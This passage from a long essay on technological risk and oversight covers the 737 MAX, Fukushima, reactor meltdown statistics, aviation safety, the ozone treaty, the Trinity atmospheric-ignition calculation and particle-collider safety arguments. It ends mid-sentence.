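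The first version of MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres, needed signals from two kinds of sensor, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now act repeatedly, using a single sensor that measured the angle of the nose to the airflow. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) treats this as another gradual drift, in which Boeing judged each change acceptable on its own. The comparison is imperfect because NASA engineers had years of visible damage to reinterpret, whereas MCAS had hardly flown.

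The House of Representatives' transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had not told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) about a 2012 simulator test. In the test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS acted by mistake, and he judged the result catastrophic. Certification usually assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. The committee also reported that Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA in March 2016 to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. FAA officials agreed, not knowing that MCAS had been made more powerful. Boeing later admitted, in a settlement with federal prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

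About 1,500 Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them. Delegation saves the government money, as Understanding Society's *Sources of technology failure* points out, and the manufacturer's engineers usually know the aircraft best. In 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that some FAA staff knew about MCAS, but that information had reached separate groups in fragments. No group could easily see what the whole system might do, so the FAA could not judge independently whether Boeing's plans for checking MCAS were adequate.

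The FAA was captured mainly because it depended on Boeing's knowledge. But the House committee found that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour, which more knowledge alone would not have prevented.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor caused MCAS, an automatic flight-control system on the Boeing 737 MAX, to push the nose of a Lion Air jet down repeatedly until the plane crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. The crew on the plane's previous flight had met the same fault and landed safely after switching off the motor that moved the stabilizer. The crew of the flight that crashed could have done the same, but they did not work out what was happening, and their manual did not mention MCAS.

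By early December, the FAA had estimated that without a change to the software there could be about 15 more such crashes over the life of the fleet. It had reminded pilots how to switch off the motor and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same kind of fault, killing 157 people. Its pilots did switch off the motor, but they were flying too fast to move the stabilizer by hand, so they switched the motor on again. The FAA grounded the fleet three days later, after most other countries had acted. It had lacked knowledge of the danger before the first crash, but before the second it had an estimate of the danger and the power to remove it. It relied instead on a procedure that did not work at high speed.

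### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off north-eastern Japan, and the three running reactors at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site, whose main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. The water disabled electrical equipment and nearly all the backup generators. Reactors still produce heat after shutdown, and without power to cool them, all three cores melted.

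The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had several estimates of how high a tsunami could be:

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | A tsunami from Chile in 1960 | 3.1 m |
| 2002 | A method from Japan's society of civil engineers | 5.7 m |
| 2008 | An earthquake that a government panel thought possible | 15.7 m |
| 2008 | Traces of a tsunami in the year 869 | About 9 m |

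In June 2008, TEPCO's staff showed an executive, Sakae Muto, an estimate that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. They thought a sea wall would take about four years to build. In July, Muto decided to ask the civil engineers' society for more research and leave the plant as it was in the meantime. TEPCO gave the regulator this estimate on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami. The regulator had known since 2006 that a wave reaching the level of the site could cut off all power, and since 2009 about calculations based on the tsunami of 869, but it did not order TEPCO to strengthen the plant.

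The executives had some reason for doubt, because experts disagreed about whether such an earthquake could happen off Fukushima. The government's panel put the chance at about 6 per cent in 30 years for any particular stretch of that coast, or roughly 1 in 500 a year. Even if an executive gave the panel only a one in ten chance of being right, and such an earthquake would flood the plant, the risk was still about 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the usual limit of one severe accident in 10,000 years of reactor operation. Uncertainty about the estimate justified more research, but it did not justify leaving the plant unprotected in the meantime.

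An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made in 2012 and said the industry had captured its regulator. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and TEPCO, the operator, knew far more about its plants than the officials did. However, Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable, because a sea wall built for the tsunami estimated in 2008 would probably not have stopped the actual one, which was larger and came from a different direction.

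Besides a wall, watertight doors and a few generators uphill would have protected Fukushima Daiichi against a wide range of waves, like the tortoise's shell in Ashby's example. One generator at the plant that stood on higher ground and needed no seawater for cooling survived and kept two other reactors safe. At the Tokai plant to the south, the owner had recently raised the wall around the seawater pumps after the local prefecture published a new estimate. The tsunami there stayed below the top of the wall. Water got in through unfinished work and disabled one pump, but enough equipment survived to cool the reactor.

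### A comparison with air traffic control

All these inquiries followed a disaster, so they cannot show how many other organisations had the same weaknesses but no disaster. Vaughan tried to correct for this by comparing NASA with American air traffic control, which has stayed safe even though it also depends on Congress for money, works to a timetable and has spent long periods short of funds. She watched and interviewed controllers at four sites in the Boston area at intervals between 2000 and 2017.

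The controllers sat close enough to hear each other and argued openly. A controller who had no room for another aircraft could refuse to accept it from a colleague. From the 1990s, controllers also had a legal right to help design new equipment and working arrangements. In 2004, controllers from Boston and Manchester, New Hampshire, moved into a large new control room where they could not hear each other well and supervisors could not reach them quickly. A group of managers, union representatives and controllers who understood the problem fixed it by rearranging the room and dividing up the airspace differently. Thiokol's engineers had also understood their problem but were not able to fix it.

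The comparison is strong evidence that a shortage of money does not by itself cause disasters. It is weaker evidence that the controllers' authority kept them safe, because the two organisations differ in many other ways. Controllers handle tens of thousands of flights a day in familiar types of aircraft and usually learn of a mistake within minutes, whereas NASA flew an experimental vehicle a few times a year. Vaughan's study adds a case of success that had been missing, but we would need many more to separate the effects of authority from those of practice and quick feedback.

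### Warnings that look obvious afterwards

In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events that could have ended in several ways. Those who learned the actual outcome rated it as more likely than those who did not. This hindsight bias makes it hard to judge fairly what managers should have known before an accident.

Feynman compared flying with damaged seals to playing Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that a person who plays Russian roulette knows he may die, while NASA's staff believed each launch was safe. The objection is stronger for Columbia than for Challenger. In 1978, engineers had warned that the seals could fail catastrophically, and one Thiokol engineer had thought the company should stop shipping boosters until it solved the problem. The Board found no similar growth in concern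 about foam before Columbia's last flight.

Even a written warning is weaker evidence than it seems. Investigators work back from the accident to the one memo that mattered, but managers may have had hundreds of others to deal with, as Perrow argued about Three Mile Island. Investigators could allow for this by checking how many of a random sample of the other warnings looked just as alarming. They could also consider what a response would have required. Waiting for a warmer day, photographing a wing and raising a few generators were all small measures compared with the possible loss, so managers did not need to be sure that the warnings were right before acting on them.

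### Why inquiries recommend more procedure

After Challenger, NASA moved control of the shuttle to headquarters, created a safety office, improved its records of faults and rewrote the rules for launch reviews. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that, before Columbia, NASA had again built up layers of panels and processes that gave people false confidence. It warned that making an organisation more complex can create new ways for it to fail. Barkett and colleagues argue that new rules alone are unlikely to stop the normalisation of deviance, because it happens among people who are following the rules.

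Procedures remain a popular remedy partly because they are easy to check. An inquiry can find out within a year whether an agency has opened an office or added a signature to a form, but not whether managers have started listening to engineers. Inquiries also tend to concentrate on the last people who could have prevented the accident. Jones argues that much of the shuttle's danger came from its design, which put a fragile craft beside the fuel tanks and gave the crew no way to escape during launch. Those choices were very expensive to reverse by 1986, and it was easier to recommend better management. He also claims that both accidents ultimately resulted from NASA's decision to abandon risk analysis during the Apollo programme, but this is much harder to test.

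After Challenger, NASA also redesigned the booster joint, adding a third O-ring and heaters, and none of the 110 later flights was lost to a seal failure. The new review procedures did not prevent the foam strike that destroyed Columbia. The comparison is a little unfair, because the redesign had to prevent one known fault, while the reviews had to catch faults whose seriousness nobody had yet recognised.

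## The long record of aviation, nuclear power and pollution control

The space shuttle flew only a few times a year, so its safety record grew slowly. Airlines make more than 100,000 flights a day, and the records of aviation, nuclear power and pollution control all go back more than half a century. These records include the successes that accident inquiries leave out, and they are long enough to test a well-known argument that societies usually act too late to control a technology.

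### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that society can easily change a technology while it is young, but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Croy, *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996). His example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution they would cause. By the time everyone knew about the pollution, so many other technologies depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

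Collingridge thought predicting a technology's effects was hopeless. He advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they can discover and correct quickly and cheaply, even if those technologies cost more at the start. Croy objects that nobody can follow this advice without some of the foresight that Collingridge ruled out. A carmaker who could not foresee smog in 1908 could not have budgeted for detecting it. Croy adds that few technologies are as new as the car was then, and that anyone planning an electric car in 1990 could predict many of its effects.

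Car pollution turned out to be easier to control than the dilemma suggests. In 1970 the US Congress told manufacturers to cut the main pollutants from new cars by about 90 per cent, and they did so mostly by fitting catalytic converters. New American cars now emit roughly 99 per cent less of most common pollutants than those of the 1960s. The converters needed unleaded petrol but no changes to roads or suburbs. People's dependence on cars has been much harder to change, because that would mean changing the whole network of roads and suburbs. The dilemma therefore applies better to harms that come from a whole network than to harms that one added part can remove.

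### Where societies have managed risk well

Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, tests the dilemma on about 40 years of environmental and safety regulation. He separates the conditions for knowledge from the conditions for control. Knowledge means knowing what the risks are, what causes them and what would reduce them. Control means having the technical skill, legal authority and political support to act. He finds that the two vary a good deal from one kind of risk to another:

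| Kind of risk | Knowledge | Control | Examples | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar harm | Good | Adequate but often late | Exhaust fumes, industrial waste | Better |
| Rare disasters in complex systems | Weak | Strong | Nuclear power, airliners | Better |
| Dangerous research | Very weak | Very strong | Recombinant DNA, particle colliders | Better |
| Newly discovered cause of harm | Weak at first | Weak at first | Ozone depletion, acid rain | Worse |
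| Harm that depends on how people respond | Weak | Weak | Smartphones and driving | Worse |
| Loosely defined technology | Weak | Hard to aim | Nanotechnology, artificial intelligence | Worse |

New technologies often cause harm in familiar ways because, as Parson writes, "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". If a new kind of factory emits sulphur dioxide, regulators already know where the gas goes and what it does. Regulation still tends to come late, because the industry resists it until the damage is large and the remedy is cheap. Parson cites estimates that pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused 23,600 deaths in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after controls had tightened. He accepts that late control is good enough only if the environment can withstand the damage and nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly.

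Nuclear power and aviation have the opposite combination, with weak understanding and strong oversight. Nobody can fully analyse how a reactor might fail, but there are few reactors, technically competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules in principle. Regulators and operators can therefore demand backups and safety margins throughout, including some that may be unnecessary. If the safety record is in fact good, this is the clearest case so far of oversight making up for weak understanding.

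Parson himself cautions that a low death toll over a few decades does not prove that people have managed a rare danger well, and that the same precautions do not yet cover nuclear waste or the diversion of material for weapons. He also defends nuclear power's record by comparing it with coal, but the comparison is better evidence that coal is dangerous than that nuclear power is under control. He says the United States could replace its coal plants with Chernobyl-type reactors, suffer up to three Chernobyls a year and still save thousands of lives. But he puts Chernobyl's eventual toll at about 4,000, so three a year would kill about 12,000 people, only around 1,000 fewer than coal did in 2010. On an earlier United Nations estimate of 10,000 deaths, which he also mentions, even two a year would kill more people than coal did.

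Knowledge and control can also affect each other. Parson describes an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that when nobody is sure how many fish a fleet can safely catch, the people who profit from fishing press officials to accept the more optimistic estimates. Giving officials more power won't help if industry pressure determines what they believe.

### The ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) seemed harmless for more than 40 years. They do not burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers used them in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Each chlorine atom destroys many molecules of ozone, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer.

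Parson explains that such discoveries lead to slow and bitter disputes because scientists sincerely disagree about a new mechanism, and firms that already sell the product have a reason to prolong the disagreement. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the first international limits took another nine years. Meanwhile, the US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual loss of ozone from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. A year later, British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone over their Antarctic station was disappearing every spring. No model had predicted this, because the models left out reactions on the surface of cloud particles.

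Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, about two weeks before researchers announced strong evidence that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole. The treaty required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, which would not have been enough. But it required them to review the limits at least every four years in light of new science. In 1990 they agreed to stop making CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries moved their deadline forward to 1996. This is close to what Collingridge recommended, since the first target was wrong but easy to correct.

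A later breach of the treaty shows how oversight and understanding worked together. In 2018 scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Governments were reporting almost no production, so inspectors who relied on the official reports would have missed the breach. Other researchers used air samples from Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The scientists had no power to close a factory, but the Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell again.

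The ozone treaty had advantages that others may lack. Only a few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to sell the substitutes. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and richer members paid poorer ones to comply. Carbon dioxide comes from far more sources, so the success with ozone is weak evidence of how well a similar treaty would work for the climate.

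### How often reactors melt down

In the early 1970s the United States government wanted to know how likely a reactor was to melt down, but it had little operating history to go on. Commercial reactors of the relevant types had run for only about 200 reactor-years, without melting any fuel, according to a summary in CCNR's *All About Meltdowns*. An earlier estimate from operating data gave only an upper limit of one major accident per 500 reactor-years. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* points out that this allowed for two accidents a year among 1,000 reactors.

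The Reactor Safety Study (1975), led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead calculated the risk from the chances that individual parts would fail. As the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* explains, analysts start with an event such as a power cut, trace every way safety systems might then work or fail, and add up the chances of those that damage the core.

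Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 20 years, each of its two backup generators fails one time in 50, and one time in five the staff cannot restore power before the core is damaged. If the generators fail independently, this sequence would damage the core once in 250,000 years. If one generator failure in ten comes from a cause that disables both, such as a flood, it would happen about once in 43,000 years, so an analysis that overlooked the shared cause would understate the likelihood of the accident by a factor of nearly six.

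The study estimated one core-damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years, the figure Weinberg used. According to a history published by the NRC, this kind of analysis was good at finding unexpected weaknesses, but its numbers were realistic only with enough data and with engineers imaginative enough to think of the important accident sequences. A review committee made a similar criticism in 1978, and the NRC withdrew its support for the study's summary in January 1979.

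Three Mile Island melted down that March, when commercial reactors had run for about 500 reactor-years, according to *The WASH-1400 Reactor Safety Study*, a later commentary. If WASH-1400's estimate was right, the chance of such an accident by then was only about 2.5 per cent. But WASH-1400 had not analysed reactors of Three Mile Island's design.

The observed meltdown rate depends on what one counts. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) cites one published figure of a serious meltdown every 3,000 reactor-years and another of one every 1,300 to 3,600. The figure of 3,000 fits five melted cores in about 15,000 reactor-years: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. Since Fukushima, roughly 400 reactors have added about 6,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. The table uses the new total of about 21,000 reactor-years, and its last column gives the chance of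 at least as many events as were counted if the 1975 estimate were right for every reactor.

| What counts as one event | Events | Reactor-years per event | Chance under the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each melted core | 5 | 4,200 | 0.5% |
| Each accident | 3 | 7,000 | 9% |
| Each accident except Chernobyl | 2 | 10,500 | 28% |

The 0.5 per cent figure is misleading because it treats the three cores at Fukushima as independent, although one tsunami disabled them all. Counting accidents rather than damaged cores is fairer, and by that measure the estimate looks too optimistic but could still be right. Leaving out Chernobyl because of its unusual design makes the estimate look more plausible. But Downer points out that if an accident in one design is irrelevant to others, so are that design's years without accidents. Excluding both would leave little record to test the estimate against.

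The 1975 study underestimated some risks, as later experience showed. In a study of five plants, the NRC said analysts and operators had since discovered dependencies between systems, and shared causes of failure, that were less well recognised in 1975. It advised caution about any estimate below one in 100,000 reactor-years.

### Peer review among nuclear plants

After Three Mile Island, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Roughly every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants spends a couple of weeks watching people work, then grades the plant. INPO does not publish the grades, but chief executives learn them in front of their peers, and a plant's grade affects its insurance premiums. INPO also circulates reports of faults, which nobody did properly after a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant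 in 1977.

Peer reviewers know how a nuclear plant works, so they rely less than most inspectors on what its managers tell them. They also have a reason to be strict, because a meltdown at one plant could lead the public to demand that all of them close. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's 1994 book on the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the companies' shared risk.

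INPO cannot close a plant, however, and its history suggests that it needs the backing of a regulator that can. For years it criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the company's directors that management was at fault, and the two top executives soon left.

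Reviewers from the same industry can also share its blind spots. In 2002 workers repairing the reactor at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid of the pressure vessel. A steel lining less than a centimetre thick was holding in the cooling water. Neither INPO nor the NRC's inspectors had noticed the damage.

Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from several per reactor per year in the early 1980s to fewer than one. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979, and plants bought better simulators and gained experience. Every American company with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so there are no similar plants without peer review to compare them with.

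### Why airliners are so safe

There was one fatal airline accident for every 5.6 million flights between 2021 and 2025, according to the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body (IATA, 2026). A decade earlier, there was one for every 3.5 million. In 1929, there were 51 fatal commercial accidents, about one for every million miles flown, according to a *Book Review* by Downer (2017). If an average flight today covers 1,000 miles, the fatal accident rate per mile has fallen more than 5,000-fold since 1929.

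Downer thinks this record should be surprising. The FAA requires each critical system to fail less than once in a billion flight hours, and a single test aircraft would have to fly for 114,000 years to demonstrate that. Engineers therefore test the parts and calculate how the whole will behave, but they can't be sure that the tests resemble real conditions. For example, the FAA has engines tested by firing dead birds into them, and *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes a dispute over how fast the birds should travel. The FAA chose 200 knots because it believed a faster bird would do less damage to the most vulnerable part of the blade, but the pilots' association doubted this. An aircraft's certification depends on thousands of such judgements, yet most new airliners are about as safe as engineers calculated.

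Downer argues that the calculations matter much less than they appear to. Airliners change so slowly that the FAA can mostly assume a new one will be about as reliable as its predecessors, which have flown many millions of hours. Manufacturers adopted electronic flight controls and composite materials only after air forces had used them for decades. When an aircraft crashes, investigators look for the cause and designers correct it. After two De Havilland Comets broke up in 1953 and 1954, investigators found that stress at the corners of the square windows had cracked the metal, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since. The lesson continued to apply because later airliners were built in much the same way.

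Concorde, which differed from earlier airliners in many ways, had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. An airliner that crashed on average once in a million flights would have had only a 5 per cent chance of crashing in that many. One accident is weak evidence, but it fits Downer's view that engineers learned to make one kind of aircraft safe, not complex machines in general.

In the other part of his explanation, Downer argues that the FAA delegates so much checking to the manufacturer's own engineers that its main task is to judge whether they are competent and honest. In 1980 the FAA had about three such delegates for each of its own certification staff, and by 1992 it had 11. Investigators reported in 1993 that delegates were doing 90 to 95 per cent of the work. The arrangement works partly because crashes are bad for business. After several DC-10 crashes in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines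 cancelled options to buy the aircraft, and its manufacturer eventually had to merge with Boeing.

The same arrangement failed with the 737 MAX, when the FAA misjudged Boeing's people. Trust built up over decades can persist after a company loses the habits that earned it. In 2024, a panel blew out of another 737 MAX. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer calls this accident ominous because it came from a simple, preventable error in manufacturing or maintenance.

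If Downer is right, aviation is safe largely because engineers know how similar aircraft have performed, which is less than technical understanding in the strict sense. Nuclear power cannot copy this method because reactors are few and vary widely. Even if all 400 had run without an accident since the start of the nuclear age, they would not have run long enough to demonstrate the reliability regulators require. Building many identical reactors, as France did, can help people learn faster, but it also spreads any hidden fault. In 2022 the owner of France's reactors had to keep about a dozen offline because of cracks or suspected cracks in their pipes.

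### The Office of Technology Assessment

Regulators in these industries get much of their knowledge from operators and manufacturers. In 1972 Congress created its own independent source of knowledge, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The OTA had its own specialists, answered to a board divided equally between the two parties, and wrote about 750 reports, but it could not make anyone follow them.

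According to Downer, a 1988 OTA report found that the FAA's staff lacked the expertise to make good technical judgements. The finding was sound, but neither Congress, which could have paid for more specialists, nor the FAA did enough about it. By 1993 the FAA had identified a need for 23 senior technical experts but had only 11 posts for them, of which eight were filled.

Congress stopped funding the OTA in 1995, saving a little over $20 million a year. The new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's own budget, and critics said its reports duplicated other work and often arrived too late to affect a vote. Parson also thinks formal technology assessment has rarely achieved its aim of guiding decisions in advance, and has tended to drift towards easier questions.

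The closure shows that a body supplying only understanding depends on politicians wanting to hear from it. It doesn't show that the reports were useless, and nobody has measured whether Congress made worse decisions without them. Congress evidently missed some of what it had lost, because its audit office later began assessing technology and set up a larger team to do so in 2019.

### Oversight, understanding, wealth or luck

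No one died in a commercial passenger jet accident in 2017, and President Trump credited his own strictness. Clearfield and Tilcsik (2018), in *Why flying is safer than ever*, respond that accidents had been falling for decades and that American airlines had not had a fatal accident since 2013. They credit good management and design. But the falling accident rate cannot by itself show what made flying safer, because regulation, engineering and incomes all improved over the same decades.

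Between 2021 and 2025, African airlines had 5.37 jet accidents per million flights and those in North Asia had 0.14, according to IATA. Airlines in both regions buy most of their jets from the same few manufacturers, so a better understanding of aircraft design can't explain most of this 38-fold gap. Stricter oversight might explain it, but rich countries tend to have that along with newer aircraft, longer runways, better radar and more money for training, any of which might also explain it.

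Airlines that pass IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The audit may make airlines safer, but safe airlines are also more likely to apply for it and pass. Prompt investigation does not explain the differences in accident rates between regions. Russia and its neighbours completed 81 per cent of accident reports as international rules require, compared with 67 per cent in North Asia, but North Asia's accident rate was less than a tenth of theirs.

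Chance affects aviation's safety record less than nuclear power's. The latest five-year figure for aviation covers about 30 fatal accidents, so chance could move it by roughly a third in either direction, which is far too little to explain the improvement since 1929. Nuclear power has had only three major accidents, so one more or one fewer would change its record by a third. Researchers could separate the effects of oversight and wealth in aviation by tracking the same aircraft models in countries that reformed their inspectorates at different times, but reactor meltdowns are too rare for a similar study.

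## Decisions that rested on calculation alone

Three major nuclear accidents provide little experience to learn from, and people have had to make some decisions with none. Wildavsky's trial and error cannot work if the feared accident would kill everyone, because no one would be left to learn from it. People then have to calculate the risk in advance and decide how far to trust the calculation.

### Whether the air would burn

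In 1942, at a meeting in Berkeley about the design of an atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. The heat might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, and the energy they released might fuse the nitrogen around them, spreading the reaction across the planet.

*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how physicists assessed the risk that an atomic bomb would start a chain reaction of nitrogen fusion in the air. Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that this was very unlikely. J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to consult Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot gases cool, and they concluded that only experiments could confirm that the air was safe. Nobody measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse before the first atomic bomb exploded in the Trinity test in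 July 1945.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in a secret report the following year. They compared the rate at which fusing nitrogen adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which fast electrons lose energy by giving off X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses. They called the losses divided by the gains the "safety factor".

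The three physicists understood the energy losses much better than the gains, so they exaggerated the gains. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei react whenever they touch, and that each reaction releases as much energy as possible. Even then, the safety factor stayed above 1, falling to about 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. A bomb would have had to split more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium to heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, while the Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

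Later measurements supported the calculation. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure these reactions, and its physicists found that nitrogen fuses less readily than Teller's group had assumed. Wiescher and Langanke add that bombs heat the air to only a few million degrees. But the measurements came years after Trinity, when the United States was already planning much larger bombs.

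The people who checked the argument were probably the best qualified in the world, but they were also building the bomb. The government kept the 1946 report secret until 1979, so outsiders could not check it for mistakes. The report called for more work because its argument was complicated and rested on few measurements.

Accounts differ even on whether anyone assigned a probability to the disaster. The novelist Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton, wrote in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Bethe replied in 1976 that there had never been any such probability, because ignition was impossible.

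### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected about 6 megatons, but it produced 15. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) calls it the largest nuclear test in American history.

Most of the lithium in the bomb's fuel was lithium-7, and the rest was lithium-6. The designers knew that neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuses easily, and they treated lithium-7 as almost inert. But very fast neutrons also split lithium-7, producing tritium and leaving a neutron free to cause further reactions.

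According to the National Security Archive's *Castle BRAVO at 70*, the explosion created a cloud of fallout 100 miles wide, and more than 230 people had to leave nearby atolls. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew died.

The forecast for Castle Bravo and the ignition calculation came from the same laboratory, and both concerned reactions between light nuclei. Bravo's designers made a best estimate, while Teller's group looked for an upper limit. An upper limit can still hold despite many mistakes that would make a best estimate wrong. If the designers had assumed that all the lithium would react, they would probably have evacuated a much larger area. But an upper limit covers only the processes that the physicists thought to include.

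### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use Castle Bravo as an example of a general problem. When a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, it gives the chance on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The overall chance is

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

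Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The second half of the formula then comes to one in a million. The first half is just under one in a billion, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the figure in the report.

| Calculated risk | Chance of a flaw | Risk if flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 |
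| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 1 in 500 million |

When the calculated risk is 1 in 10, a possible flaw in the calculation makes almost no difference to the overall risk. When the calculated risk is tiny, lowering it further barely reduces the overall risk, but a second team that finds mistakes can reduce it tenfold. The same reasoning applies to Bethe's claim that ignition was impossible, which set the calculated risk to zero but left the risk from a mistake in the calculation unchanged.

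Ord and colleagues estimate the chance that an argument is flawed by dividing it into its theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old rested on an incomplete theory, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth. Bravo's designers had an adequate theory but left a reaction out of their model. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, when one program produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric. If each part has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the whole argument has about a 3 in 1,000 chance.

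Flaws are common. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital studies suggest that 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses are wrong. But these figures are only a rough guide to how likely a flaw is in a physics argument that many people have checked, and many flaws do not change an argument's conclusion.

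It is harder to estimate the risk if the argument is flawed, and the last row of the table shows how much depends on this estimate. Critics worry that the formula would forbid almost anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the same objection under the name "Pascal's mugging" and argues that people have to work with rough and disputed probabilities whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

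The formula therefore cannot replace technical understanding. Someone has to judge whether a proposed mechanism is plausible, and that judgement can change the result by a factor of hundreds. Ord and colleagues accept that their argument may be wrong too. But even someone who gives it only a 10 per cent chance of being right should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in 10 million.

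### Particle colliders

Before Brookhaven National Laboratory switched on its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in 2000, some people feared that it might create "strangelets". These are hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets, until they had converted the whole Earth.

The main reassurance was that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. However, a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would fly off at high speed, while one made in a collider might stay where it was. In 1999, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz allowed for this difference by calculating how many slow strangelets would end up inside stars and make them explode. They used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to put the risk at less than two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran. At that limit, the expected number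 of deaths in a population of 6 billion would be 12 a year.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the calculated risk.

The argument had a gap, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so they would see an intact world even if such disasters destroyed most planets. Tegmark and Bostrom closed the gap by using the Earth's age. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion a year.

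The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed the gap in its safety argument, which supports Ord and colleagues' claim that experts miss serious flaws. However, the repaired argument was just as reassuring as the original, so the case also shows that a flawed safety argument can have a correct conclusion.

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which the European physics laboratory CERN started in 2008, raised fears about microscopic black holes. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered with three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

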